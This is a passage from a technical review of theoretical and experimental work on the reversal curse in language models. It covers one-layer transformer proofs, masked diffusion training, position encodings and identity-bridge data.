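For a vocabulary of ten tokens and two pairs, with $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this condition requires about 170 trillion dimensions, far more than any real model has. But the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Zhu and colleagues report that in practice $d$ only needs to be on the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary size. In their transformer experiments, the curse persisted when the embedding dimension was much smaller than the vocabulary, and most of the learned embeddings were still nearly orthogonal. The one-step calculation is the better reason to expect the effect at ordinary sizes, because it shows directly that a small overlap between two inputs transfers little from one to the other.

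### The same asymmetry in a one-layer transformer

Zhu and colleagues' other model is a transformer with one attention layer. It follows a framework from *Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a study of how such models learn to predict the next token. Each training sentence has three tokens: an entity, a relation and another entity. "Tom → John" means that Tom is John's parent, and "John ← Tom" means that John is Tom's child.

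To predict the last token, the model uses the relation token as a query to distribute attention over the tokens before it. It sums the embeddings of those tokens, weighted by attention, and scales the sum to length 1. It then multiplies the result by a value matrix and compares it with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary to get the logits.

The parameters of these steps enter the predictions only through two products:

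$$Y=U\,W_V^\top U^\top,\qquad Z=\frac{U\,W_Q W_K^\top U^\top}{\sqrt d}$$

$U$ holds the embeddings of all $M$ tokens, $W_V$ is the value matrix, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the query and key matrices. $Y$ and $Z$ each have one row and one column per token. $Y_{i,j}$ is the effective weight from input token $i$ to output token $j$, and $Z_{i,j}$ controls how strongly query token $i$ attends to token $j$.

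In this framework the query token cannot attend to itself. A three-token sentence therefore leaves only one token to attend to, the first entity, which gets all the attention whatever the value of $Z$. The prediction then reduces to a softmax over one row of $Y$, a result that the paper states as Proposition 4.2:

$$p(x_3\mid x_1,x_2)=\frac{\exp Y_{x_1,x_3}}{\sum_{v}\exp Y_{x_1,v}}$$

This is again the bilinear model with one-hot embeddings, with $Y$ in place of $\Theta$. A training step on a sentence changes only the row for the sentence's first token.

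The dataset contains many entity pairs, each with its own two tokens. Some pairs appear in both orders, "A → B" and "B ← A", to show that the relations are inverses. Others appear only as "A → B", and at test time the model must predict A after "B ←". The remaining pairs appear only as "B ← A", and the model must predict B after "A →". Training starts from $Y=Z=0$, so that every token has probability $1/M$, and uses one sentence at a time.

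Lemma 2 describes the weights after $t$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ on $N$ training sentences, for a vocabulary well above 100 tokens and $t$ at least of order $N\ln M/\eta$. For a training sentence $(x_1,x_2,x_3)$,

$$Y_{x_1,x_3}\gtrsim\ln\frac{M\eta t}{N},\qquad Y_{x_1,v}\lesssim-\frac1M\ln\frac{M\eta t}{N}\quad\text{for } v\neq x_3$$

The symbols $\gtrsim$ and $\lesssim$ leave out constant factors. The weight to the correct answer keeps growing, but more and more slowly, because the gradient shrinks as the probability approaches 1. For a held-out sentence, every entry in the row of $x_1$ is still exactly 0.

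Theorem 3 translates these weights into probabilities. For a constant $c>0$ and large enough $t$, every training sentence satisfies

$$p(x_3\mid x_1,x_2)\ge 1-(M-1)\left(\frac{M\eta t}{N}\right)^{-c}$$

which tends to 1 as training goes on. For every held-out sentence, the probability of the correct answer is at most $1/M$, and the proof shows that it equals $1/M$. The same method shows that a model trained separately on "A → B" and "B → C" does not learn to predict C when asked directly what A leads to in two steps.

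The reverse prediction fails in this model because B is never the first token of a training sentence, so its row never changes. If a pair appears only as "A → B", A is also never a prediction target anywhere in the data. This makes no difference in the one-layer model, since a sentence such as "Ann ← Tom" would train the row for Ann and leave the row for John unchanged. It may matter a great deal in larger transformers. Reversal accuracy fell to 0% when Coda-Forno and colleagues trained with next-token loss on sentences preceded by partly blanked copies but never blanked out A.

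B's row stays unchanged partly because the training sentences end with B. In ordinary text, other tokens follow B, so the same update rule does change B's row. It raises the weight to the next token and slightly lowers the weight to every other token, including A.

### A model that ignores the relation

The relation token $x_2$ does not appear on the right-hand side of the formula in Proposition 4.2, so the trained model gives the same output for "Tom →" and "Tom ←". Once it has learned that Tom is the parent of John, it also outputs John when asked whose child Tom is.

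The result on chained facts has the same problem. Its training data include triples in which "A → B" and "A ⇝ C" both occur, where ⇝ stands for the indirect relation. The model has only one row for A, so it cannot predict B after one relation and C after the other. The theorem avoids this conflict because it concerns only held-out triples, for which A has one answer in the training data. Given A and the indirect relation from one of these triples, the model predicts B with high probability.

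The model therefore cannot represent the rule that ← inverts →, whatever its weights. It could still pass the test, because each entity has only one partner and a symmetric $Y$ would answer correctly in both directions. So the failure comes from training rather than a lack of capacity. Many tables fit the training sentences, and gradient descent starting from zero finds one with blank untrained rows.

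But removing all the sentences that appear in both orders, which are supposed to teach the rule, would leave the held-out probabilities at exactly $1/M$. These sentences have no effect because Theorem 3 assumes a model in which learning one row cannot affect another. The theorem therefore shows that under next-token training, the lack of a direct signal is enough to cause the curse when there is no indirect signal either. It does not show that a model able to represent the rule would fail to infer it from examples.

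Zhu and colleagues also analyse relations written with two tokens, such as "A R₁ R₂ B" for "A is the friend of B". The query token R₂ can now attend to both A and R₁, so the attention scores in $Z$ matter. Tian and colleagues had proved that, under certain conditions, attention moves towards tokens that occur with only one answer and away from tokens that occur with many. Nearly all the attention then goes to A, and the earlier argument applies again, at least approximately. (The proof treats the logits for each context as parameters that train separately. Zhu and colleagues justify this for cases in which the weight left on R₁ is much smaller than $1/\sqrt N$.)

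The relation is still unnecessary in this version, and the model learns to ignore it. However, friendship is its own inverse, so the model does not need to distinguish two relations. A symmetric $Y$ would express the rule that friendship is mutual, but training does not produce one. The friendship example is therefore a somewhat better illustration of a rule that the model could represent but does not learn, although in this proof, too, what the model learns about one pair cannot carry over to another.

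### The remaining assumptions

The result depends little on starting from zero. Tian and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that, in a newly initialized model, the entries of $Y$ and $Z$ come from products of random vectors and are close to zero. If B's row started with other values, training in this model would not change them, and the reverse probability would stay at its initial level instead of at $1/M$.

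Zhu and colleagues state that the failure persists in the bilinear model even if training starts from parameters that already capture the idea of reversal. Their formal condition requires only that the new facts start with probabilities near chance. Earlier training can affect an update in this model only through the current probabilities, because the update always has the form $\eta\,x(y-\bar v)^\top$. In a network with several layers, the gradient for one layer also depends on the weights in the others. A pretrained network could therefore respond to a new fact in a way that the bilinear model cannot, so this part of the theorem does not establish the same result for fine-tuned language models.

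The relation does not affect the prediction because a query token cannot attend to itself. In a standard transformer, the last token also contributes to the output, so training would make "←" raise the probability of the entities that followed it in the training data. A held-out A never followed "←" in training, so its probability would probably fall below $1/M$.

The asymmetry in the weights also appears without this rule. Jeon and colleagues derived it for a one-layer model with ordinary causal attention and a context of any length. If the context contains A but not B, and B is the token to predict, the gradient is exactly zero for every weight that leads out of B. Their corresponding theorem about probabilities covers only two-token sequences, and they note that adding a relation token can change the details.

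Zhu and colleagues also represent every entity by a single token in both of their theoretical models. They tested longer names in experiments but left the theory for such names to future work.

The most consequential assumption is that $Y$ is a free matrix whose entries training can adjust independently. In a real transformer, $Y$ is a product of smaller matrices, and the weights from A to B and from B to A both depend on the embeddings of A and B. If $W_V$ were fixed as the identity matrix and only the embeddings were trainable, $Y$ would equal $UU^\top$, which is symmetric, and the model would learn both directions at once. Zhu and colleagues accept that the two weights may be related, but say that the correlation is weak in practice. In *Y* as they train it, one row governs what a token predicts and one column governs when the model predicts that token, and nothing links the two. *Is the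 Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* instead proposes that the curse arises because transformers form inconsistent and entangled representations of concepts.

In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), four of whom had worked on the reversal proofs, showed that treating a product of matrices as one free matrix can hide a model's ability to generalize. They trained one-layer models on where each person lives and, for only some people, which language they speak. A model with separate output and value matrices inferred the other people's languages from where they live, but a model that merged the two matrices into one did not, even though the task and loss were the same.

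The difference arises because gradient descent on separate matrices tends to find a product with a small nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. Such a matrix tends to use the same few directions for many facts, so what the model learns about one person can carry over to another. Huang and colleagues therefore warn researchers to consider carefully whether the merged form suits the task they are studying.

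*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer with separate matrices also fails the plain reversal task if it trains only on forward statements. Zhu and colleagues' conclusion therefore depends less on their choice of a free matrix than it might seem, but it still applies only to one-layer transformers and a particular kind of training data.

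### Why not make the weights symmetric?

If asymmetric weights cause the curse, one remedy is to make them symmetric. Zhu and colleagues consider two ways to do this without changing the data or the left-to-right architecture.

One option is to constrain the parameters so that any step that strengthens "A → B" also strengthens "B ← A", for suitable relations and entities. They argue that finding such a constraint would be extremely difficult for even one pair of relations in a large model, and language contains a great many such pairs. The other option is to replace cross-entropy with a loss that treats both directions alike. They again object that the model might also learn sentences like "tall is John".

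The one-layer model shows why the objection is sound. If $Y$ were symmetric, learning to predict "tall" after "John is" would equally raise the score of "John" after "tall is". The model could not restrict this symmetry to relations that have an inverse, because its predictions do not depend on the relation. "John" is also a poor answer to "Who is tall?", because many people are tall. A useful symmetry would have to depend on the relation and on whether the description picks out one person.

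The objection does not apply to every alternative to next-token training. Masked training can hide "John" in "John is tall" and train the model to predict the missing word, which does not reward the word order "tall is John". Zhu and colleagues' argument is therefore a reason not to make every association symmetric, but it leaves open whether a model should also learn to predict earlier words from later ones.

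### The 24-layer experiment

To test whether the asymmetry persists in deeper networks, Zhu and colleagues trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch. The default model had 24 layers with 12 attention heads each. The training sentences again had three tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 800. Two sets of 200 tokens served as entities, and each entity in one set was paired with one in the other.

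Of the 200 pairs, 140 appeared in training in both orders. The other 60 appeared in one randomly chosen order, and the team held out the opposite order for testing. This gave 340 training sentences and 60 test sentences. Each model trained for 3,000 passes through the data, and the team averaged the results over ten random seeds.

The probability of the correct answer approached 1 on the training sentences. On the held-out sentences it never rose above that of a uniform guess over the vocabulary, and in places it fell below. These networks had none of the restrictions the proofs rely on. They could use the relation token, their embeddings were trained, and their layers shared parameters across all the facts. The experiment is therefore better evidence than Theorem 3 that examples of reversal in the data do not automatically teach a transformer to reverse other facts.

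The team also tested for the asymmetry directly by giving the trained model a single entity and recording the logits of all possible partners. The correct partner's logit was large in both directions for pairs trained in both orders, but for pairs trained in one order it was large in the trained direction and close to zero in the other. This matches Lemma 2, although a prompt without a relation token measures a general association between two entities more than the answer to a particular question.

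The networks scored at or below chance on the held-out sentences, where a uniform guess over 800 tokens gives the right answer a probability of 1/800. A model that had learned only which set of 200 entities follows each relation could reach 1/200 by guessing within the set. The networks did worse than that, probably because the correct answer to a held-out question had never been a prediction target in training. They could therefore learn which individual entities never follow a relation, as well as which kind of entity does.

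The held-out probability therefore mixes two effects, a missing association from B to A and a general bias against answering A. Comparing the correct answer with other entities that had never been targets would separate these effects. Berglund and colleagues made this kind of comparison between correct and random names and found no sign of an association. The near-zero logits also suggest that there is none.

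The team tried 12 and 48 layers, vocabularies from 20 to 2,000 tokens, entities of up to three tokens, different ways of encoding position, and fixed instead of trainable embeddings, and reversal failed in every case. But all the sentences were short strings of arbitrary symbols, and even the largest vocabulary provided only 350 pairs in both orders from which to learn the rule. These experiments do not show how a model would behave after seeing far more examples of inverse relations.

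Two further experiments by the same team show that generalization depends on more than the loss. In one, each training sequence stated a fact, "A R B", and then its reversal, so the model could complete the reversal by copying the first token of the sequence. It succeeded on combinations of A and B that it had not seen. The other experiment tested chained facts. Models had failed when the entities in a chain had unrelated tokens, but when the entities shared a token, like a common surname, the models drew conclusions that training had never stated for those chains. Both experiments used next-token cross-entropy, so the difference came from how the data let the model connect one prediction with another.

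Zhu and colleagues did not vary weight decay, which they kept at 0.9. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on invented families, reversal succeeded only when weight decay was 1.0 or more, and then only in some runs. The two values are not directly comparable, because the data differed and the strength of weight decay in AdamW, the optimizer Zhu and colleagues used, also depends on the learning rate. But weight decay affects the pressure on a network to store many facts with the same parameters, which the proofs leave out, so keeping it fixed leaves a gap in an otherwise broad set of tests.

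## Why masked training carries over to the reversed question

Masked training makes a model predict A from B, which next-token training never does if A always comes before B. That seems to explain why masked models do better on reversed questions. Jeon and colleagues (February 2026, revised October) argue that this explanation is incomplete.

When masked training hides A in "A is B", the model sees "[blank] is B" and predicts A from a B to the right of the blank. In the reversed question, "B is [blank]", B is to the left. A model that stored separate associations for each distance and direction could fill the first blank perfectly and do no better than chance on the second. But trained masked models carry over some of what they learn to the reversed question, so something besides the loss must connect the two predictions.

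Jeon and colleagues attribute the connection to how transformers handle position. In most current designs, a token's position affects how much attention the token gets, but not directly what it contributes to the prediction. An association learned with B to the right of the blank can therefore still be available when B is to the left.

### A stored weight and an attention weight

The theory covers a masked diffusion model with a single attention layer. Such a model writes text by starting from blanks and filling them in step by step, and it can use tokens on both sides of a blank to fill it.

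To fill a blank at position $i$, the model compares a query vector, computed from the mask symbol, with a key vector for the token at each position $k$. The comparison gives a score $S_{i,k}$, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights $\alpha_{i,k}$, which are positive and add up to 1. The model then adds up the tokens' value vectors in these proportions and compares the sum with an output vector for every word in the vocabulary. The logit of A at the blank is

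$$\ell_i(A)=\sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\,Y_{A,x_k}$$

The effective weight from input B to output A, $Y_{A,B}$, measures how well B's value vector matches A's output vector. (The output comes first in the subscript, the opposite of Zhu and colleagues' order.) If B is at position $j$, it adds $\alpha_{i,j}Y_{A,B}$ to the logit of A. Moving B changes the attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ but not the stored weight $Y_{A,B}$.

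Proposition 4.1 describes how masked training changes the stored weight. Suppose the correct word for the blank is A and the visible text contains B once. A gradient step of size $\eta$ then makes these changes:

$$\Delta Y_{A,B}=\eta\,\alpha_{i,j}\,\big(1-p(A)\big),\qquad \Delta Y_{C,B}=-\eta\,\alpha_{i,j}\,p(C)\quad\text{for } C\neq A$$

Masked training raises the weight from B to the correct answer and lowers the weights from B to all other words. More attention to B makes these changes larger, but their direction doesn't depend on B's position. Next-token training on "A is B" doesn't change any of these weights.

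For example, suppose a model has the vocabulary "Twain", "Clemens", "Eliot" and "Evans", with all stored weights at 0, and trains for one step of size 1 on "[blank] Clemens", where the correct word is "Twain". If the blank gives half of its attention to "Clemens", the weight from "Clemens" to "Twain" rises to 0.375 and the weights from "Clemens" to the other three words fall to −0.125. Suppose also that in the reversed question, "Clemens [blank]", the blank gives only a fifth of its attention to "Clemens". Counting only what "Clemens" contributes, the probability of "Twain" rises from 0.25 to about 0.30 in the trained order and to about 0.27 in the reversed order. The reversed prediction improves less because its blank gives less attention to "Clemens".

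The proposition assumes that training can adjust each entry of $Y$ independently, the same simplification that limits Zhu and colleagues' theorems. Jeon and colleagues also worked out the gradients for the separate matrices that make up $Y$, in a reduced model where only B contributes to the prediction. In that model, only the output matrix is certain to help the reversed prediction, and the effect of the others depends on what the model has learned.

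### Can the reversed blank still find B?

A large stored weight is of little use if the blank pays no attention to B. Attention depends on the position encoding, the method by which a transformer takes account of word order. Jeon and colleagues compare three:

- Learned absolute encodings add a trained vector for each position to the token's embedding, before the model computes queries, keys and values.
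- RoPE, or rotary encoding, rotates pairs of numbers in the query and key vectors by angles proportional to position, so that the score depends on the distance and direction between two tokens.
- ALiBi adds a fixed multiple of the signed distance to the score and does not otherwise change it.

RoPE and ALiBi don't change the value vectors, so the remaining question is whether a blank that attends to a token on its right would also attend to that token on its left.

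With ALiBi, the attention score is the dot product $q\cdot k$ plus a fixed multiple $b$ of the signed distance from the blank to B, where $q$ is the blank's query and $k$ is B's key. The score is therefore $q\cdot k+b\Delta_1$ when B is $\Delta_1$ places to the right and $q\cdot k-b\Delta_2$ when it is $\Delta_2$ places to the left. At fixed distances the two scores differ only by a constant, so their correlation is exactly 1.

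RoPE rotates each pair of numbers at its own speed. If B moves from $\Delta$ places right of the blank to $\Delta$ places left, the angle for pair $s$ changes by $2\Delta\theta_s$, where $\theta_s$ is the rotation per position. For vectors of $D$ numbers, Jeon and colleagues prove the bound

$$\mathbb E_q\big[\operatorname{Corr}(S_{\text{trained}},S_{\text{reversed}}\mid q)\big]\;\ge\;\frac{2}{D}\sum_{s=1}^{D/2}\cos(2\Delta\theta_s),\qquad \theta_s=10000^{-2(s-1)/D}$$

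The correlation is taken over variation in B's key with the query held fixed, and $\mathbb E_q$ averages over queries. With $D=128$ and a distance of 10, the reversal turns the fastest pair through more than three circles and scrambles its contribution. But two-thirds of the pairs turn by less than one radian, and the slowest turns by about 0.002. The average cosine is about 0.61, so much of the original preference for B remains. For distances up to 50 and the three vector sizes that the team checked, the bound is at least 0.337. For the two larger sizes, it is also positive at unequal distances up to 30.

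The bound depends on strong assumptions. The query must be a random normal vector, and the pairs in B's key must vary independently and by the same total amount. Each pair must also vary at least as much along the direction of the query as across it. Jeon and colleagues checked this last condition in nine trained one-layer models and found it held for only 55 to 57% of the pairs. They derive a weaker condition that allows for exceptions, but say their measurements do not confirm it either. The correlations they measured directly in trained models are therefore better evidence for RoPE than the theorem is.

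A high correlation also does not guarantee that B gets enough attention. Subtracting the same large constant from every reversed score would leave the correlation at 1 but take almost all the attention away from B, because the softmax depends on B's score relative to those of the other tokens.

### From one gradient step to the reversed answer

Jeon and colleagues' third result combines storage and attention. It asks whether a training step on "[blank] is B" lowers the loss on "B is [blank]", where the correct word is A in both cases. For a small step, a first-order expansion gives the answer:

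$$\mathcal L_{\text{reversed}}(\theta-\eta\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{trained}})=\mathcal L_{\text{reversed}}(\theta)-\eta\,\langle\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{reversed}},\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{trained}}\rangle+O(\eta^2)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. If the inner product of the two gradients is positive, training on one arrangement also helps the other. For the stored weights out of B, the inner product is

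$$\alpha_B^{\text{trained}}\,\alpha_B^{\text{reversed}}\Big[(1-p_{\text{trained}}(A))(1-p_{\text{reversed}}(A))+\sum_{C\neq A}p_{\text{trained}}(C)\,p_{\text{reversed}}(C)\Big]$$

Every factor is positive, so this part of the step always lowers the reversed loss. In the "Twain" and "Clemens" example, the bracket is 0.75 and the attention weights are 0.5 and 0.2. The formula predicts a fall of 0.075, and the exact fall is 0.074.

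The guarantee covers only the weights out of B, and only for one small step. Training also changes the queries and keys, and those changes could hurt the reversed prediction. This did not happen overall in the trained one-layer models, where the cosine similarity between the two gradients, taken over all parameters, stayed above 0.6 during training.

For a still simpler model, Jeon and colleagues prove that the reversed probability of A eventually reaches 1. B is the only token that can influence the answer, and attention is split between B and a fixed alternative that contributes nothing. Training widens the gap between $Y_{A,B}$ and every other weight out of B without limit, so even a small share of attention on B is eventually enough, provided that share does not shrink to zero. ALiBi always meets this condition. For RoPE, the proof holds the query fixed and requires it to keep a positive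 inner product with itself after rotation through the combined distance $\Delta_1+\Delta_2$. Jeon and colleagues do not expect reversed probabilities to reach 1 in practical models, where other words also receive attention and make other answers more likely.

### Letters, zeros and three position encodings

The team tested the theory on one-layer models trained from scratch. Each training sequence contained a lowercase letter, the matching capital somewhere to its right and zeros everywhere else. For the letter d and a length of three, the sequences were dD0, d0D and 0dD. The models were then tested on recovering the lowercase letter from a capital on its left, an order that never occurred in training.

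With RoPE and sequences of 10 to 40 symbols, the masked model recovered the letter in 97 to 99% of cases in the trained arrangement and in 34 to 56% in the reversed one. A one-layer next-token model learned its forward direction almost perfectly but scored 0% in reverse at every length. The two models differed in attention as well as objective, since the next-token model had a causal mask.

A second experiment kept the data, model size and masked objective fixed and changed only the position encoding. It gave these accuracies:

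| Sequence length | Arrangement | Absolute | RoPE | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Trained | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| 10 | Reversed | 11.5% | 43.1% | 99.8% |
| 20 | Trained | 97.8% | 96.8% | 99.5% |
| 20 | Reversed | 27.8% | 55.7% | 99.5% |

The averages exclude one run at length 20 that failed to learn even the trained arrangement. At length 10, changing only the encoding changed reversed accuracy by 88 percentage points. All three models had the same objective, so it cannot explain any of that difference.

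The comparison between RoPE and ALiBi is cleaner because neither puts position into the value vectors. The low scores for absolute encodings are harder to interpret. Jeon and colleagues attribute them to value vectors that change with position, so that no single stored weight works for both arrangements. But absolute encodings also change the queries and keys, and therefore the attention. In the one-layer formula, a position vector only adds a separate term to the logit and leaves $Y_{A,B}$ unchanged. The two terms can interact in the trained network's further layers, so the explanation may still be right, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the value vectors.

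Attention to the wrong token does not explain RoPE's errors. For lengths 10, 20 and 30, Jeon and colleagues measured how much attention the reversed blank gave to the capital letter. The median was between 0.57 and 0.83, and the capital received more attention than any other position in every query. Yet the models still gave the wrong answer about half the time. For any wrong answer C, the one-layer theory splits A's lead into two parts:

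$$\ell_i(A)-\ell_i(C)=\alpha_{i,j}\,(Y_{A,B}-Y_{C,B})+\sum_{k\neq j}\alpha_{i,k}\,(Y_{A,x_k}-Y_{C,x_k})$$

The first term is B's contribution, and the second is the contribution of the rest of the sequence, which here consists of the zeros and the mask symbol. If the second term is negative enough, the answer is wrong despite strong attention to B.

The training data favor a different answer, because only zeros follow the capital in every training sequence. Random masking often hides one of those zeros, so the model is directly trained to fill a blank to the right of a capital with a zero. A model that had learned the order of the symbols perfectly would not put a lowercase letter there. RoPE's 43% may therefore reflect a conflict between the stored association and what the model correctly learned about order, and ALiBi's near-perfect score may come partly from representing order less precisely.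 The next-token model also learned that zeros follow capitals, so its 0% reflects more than a missing association.

Jeon and colleagues do not recommend ALiBi in general. They note that an encoding that helps with reversal could do worse on long texts or on tasks that depend on exact order.

### The same measurements in LLaDA

LLaDA is an 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion model that uses RoPE. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned it on the celebrity parent–child pairs collected by Berglund and colleagues, stating each fact in only one order. They then compared prompts such as "[blank]'s child is Tom Holland" and "Tom Holland's parent is [blank]", where the missing person and the evidence are the same.

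LLaDA behaved much like the one-layer models. Attention scores in the two arrangements correlated positively, as did the gradients over all trainable parameters. The probability of the correct parent in the reversed prompt rose steadily during fine-tuning but stayed below the probability in the trained arrangement. Dream, a masked diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, followed the same pattern less consistently. Its developers started from a next-token model, and Jeon and colleagues suggest that some left-to-right bias may remain, though they did not test this.

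The team also measured how often each model gave exactly the right answer to the reverse question. T-REx, the third dataset in the table, contains entities with relations and descriptions.

| Model | Training objective | Parent-first facts | Child-first facts | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Masked | 48.3% | 43.7% | 81.5% |
| Dream 7B | Masked | 50.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Next-token | 15.9% | 6.9% | 2.8% |
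| Qwen-2.5 7B | Next-token | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | Next-token | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The gap is large and consistent, but these models differ in far more than their objective, including their pretraining data, which may have stated the parentage of real celebrities in both orders. This objection applies less to the rising probability during fine-tuning, which was measured within LLaDA alone. But part of that rise could come from LLaDA learning to answer such prompts with the names of parents in general. Comparing the probability of the correct parent with that of other parents from the same data would separate the two effects.

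These measurements also cannot show that the one-layer mechanism produces the transfer in LLaDA. Storage and attention are cleanly separated in the first layer of a deep network, but later layers compute their value vectors from hidden states that already mix information from several tokens and depend on position because of earlier attention. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not extend to deep models, and that they have yet to explain how the effects combine across layers and repeated filling-in steps.

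*Masks Can Be Distracting* reports that masked diffusion models use nearby information much better than distant information, even though they attend in both directions, and that a long run of mask symbols after the text can reduce their performance. The tests used information in the prompt rather than facts stored in the parameters, but answering a reversed question also depends on the blank attending to the right word.

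### What the objective still explains

On this account, a model needs both an objective that supplies the signal from B to A and an architecture that lets it use that signal when B changes position. Llama and Qwen also use RoPE, so their value vectors carry no more positional information than LLaDA's, but next-token training on one-directional facts doesn't teach them an association from B to A. The one-layer model with absolute encodings was trained with the masked objective but answered only 11.5% of the reversed questions at length 10.

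Jeon and colleagues attribute this to random masking, full attention and value vectors that do not depend on position. Full attention may not be necessary, since Coda-Forno and colleagues got a model to answer reversed questions with a causal mask. In their setup, the partly blanked copies already put the visible B to the left of the A that the model must predict, as in the reversed question, so the model has to transfer much less from one order to the other.

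In the theory, masked training stores the two directions of a fact in separate weights. Hiding A strengthens $Y_{A,B}$, hiding B strengthens $Y_{B,A}$, and neither update changes the other weight. This fits evidence from Coda-Forno and colleagues that models trained by masking store the two directions separately.

The transfer also does not require the model to understand the relation. $Y_{A,B}$ applies whenever B is visible, whatever the other words mean. For example, hiding "John" in "John is tall" during training raises the weight from "tall" to "John", which also makes "John" more likely after "tall is". Zhu and colleagues feared this side effect from symmetric losses. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism does not show whether a model can derive the inverse of a relation or recognize when a reversal is valid.

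On this account, any-order training may not fully cure the reversal curse. It lets a model learn the reverse answer from text that states a fact in only one direction, but how much of that answer the model recovers depends on the position encoding and the rest of the text. *DiffER* (2026) finds that diffusion language models are still susceptible to the curse, and attributes this to one-sided data, sparse relations and masking that breaks up names.

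## A proof that next-token training can learn the reverse from added identity sentences

Masked training adds the prediction that next-token training lacks. Ma and colleagues instead kept the next-token loss and changed the data. They trained a model on forward facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob" and added identity sentences of the form "The name of Alice is Alice". The identity sentences contain no information about who married whom, and Bob never appears before Alice in any training sentence. Ma and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer trained on this mixture still learns who Bob's wife is.

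They call the added sentences an identity bridge, an idea from *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025), which applied it to two-step questions. A model may have learned who wrote a novel and where that author was born, yet fail to answer where the novel's author was born. Lin and colleagues point out that nothing in synthetic data makes a model connect the author as the answer to one question with the same author as the subject of another. Sentences that map the author to the author supply that link. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that a simplified model cannot answer two-step questions without such sentences.

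### Which solution gradient descent prefers

Many weight settings fit the same training data, and the loss alone does not determine which one training finds. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero. Once every correct answer has the highest logit, doubling all the logits lowers the loss further, so the weights keep growing, and in the long run only their proportions matter.

The margin of an answer is its logit minus the logit of a wrong answer. Gradient descent tends towards parameter proportions that give the training examples large margins relative to the parameters' overall size. We can state the same preference as the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. This preference is called an implicit bias because it comes from the training method rather than the loss.

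What counts as small depends on the parameterization. In Ma and colleagues' model, the matrix of effective weights $W$ is the product of a value matrix $W_V$ and an output matrix $W_O$. Gradient descent favours small entries in those two matrices, and the least that a given product can cost is its nuclear norm:

$$\|W\|_*=\min_{W_VW_O^\top=W}\tfrac12\left(\|W_V\|_F^2+\|W_O\|_F^2\right)=\sum_i\sigma_i(W)$$

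$\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions. A matrix whose rows all repeat one pattern has only one nonzero singular value, which is why a small nuclear norm favours shared patterns.

### The weight matrix for two couples

The model takes an entity and a relation as input and predicts an entity. Its attention is fixed at one half on each of the two tokens. Every entity has a one-hot embedding, and so does the forward relation, "husband". The embedding of "wife" is the negative of the embedding of "husband". The identity relation, "name", has a zero embedding, since going from a wife to her husband and back returns to the wife.

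Let $W_{i,j}$ be the effective weight from input $i$ to output $j$. Apart from a constant factor, the logits of an answer $y$ for an entity $s$ are

$$\ell(y\mid s,\text{husband})=W_{s,y}+W_{\text{husband},y},\qquad \ell(y\mid s,\text{wife})=W_{s,y}-W_{\text{husband},y},\qquad \ell(y\mid s,\text{name})=W_{s,y}$$

Suppose that Alice is married to Bob and Carol to Dan. If the training data contain only the two forward facts, the solution with the smallest nuclear norm is:

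| Input | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| Carol | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.42 | 0.58 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "husband" | −0.17 | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The rows for the four people form four blocks. The block from women to men stores the forward facts, and the block from men to women would have to store the reverse facts. To find Alice's husband, we add the rows for "Alice" and "husband". Bob scores 0.75 and everyone else scores −0.25, a margin of 1.

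To score candidates for Bob's wife, we subtract the "husband" row from Bob's row. Alice and Carol both score 0.17, and the two men score −0.17. The model has learned to answer with a woman, but not which woman. By Theorem 3.3, training on forward facts alone gives the correct reverse answer exactly the same score as every other entity of its kind. Zhu and colleagues had found a similar failure for a single, unfactorized weight matrix.

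Adding identity sentences for all four people changes the solution to this:

| Input | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Carol | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bob | −0.14 | −0.58 | 0.86 | −0.14 |
| Dan | −0.58 | −0.14 | −0.14 | 0.86 |
| "husband" | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

For Bob's wife, Alice now scores 0.86, Carol 0.42, Bob −0.14 and Dan −1.14, so the correct answer leads by 0.44. By Theorem 3.4, training with identity sentences gives the correct answer a positive margin over every wrong entity, for any number of pairs. The lead grows as training continues. If the weights keep these proportions, Alice will lead Carol by about 4.4 when the training margins reach 10.

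### Why the reverse block fills

To see where the 0.44 comes from, take each block and subtract the weight to the wrong person from the weight to the right one. This leaves four numbers, one for each block. With rows for women and men as inputs and columns for women and men as outputs, the two cases are

$$\text{forward facts only: }\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\g&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{with identity sentences: }\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\g&1\end{pmatrix}$$

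where $g$ is the strength of the reverse association. Training on forward facts requires the 1 in the top right, and the identity sentences require the 1s on the diagonal. Nothing in the training data requires a positive $g$.

The nuclear norm of the full matrix is the sum of a part that depends on these four numbers and a part that depends on the block averages. With forward facts only, the first part is $1+|g|$, which is smallest at $g=0$, so any reverse association increases the norm. With identity sentences, it is $\sqrt{4+(1-g)^2}$ for $g$ between 0 and 1. This falls from 2.24 at $g=0$ to 2 at $g=1$, where the two rows are the same and a single pattern describes them both. The solution has $g=0.44$ rather than 1 because raising Alice's score after "Bob" also makes it harder to satisfy "The name of Bob is Bob".

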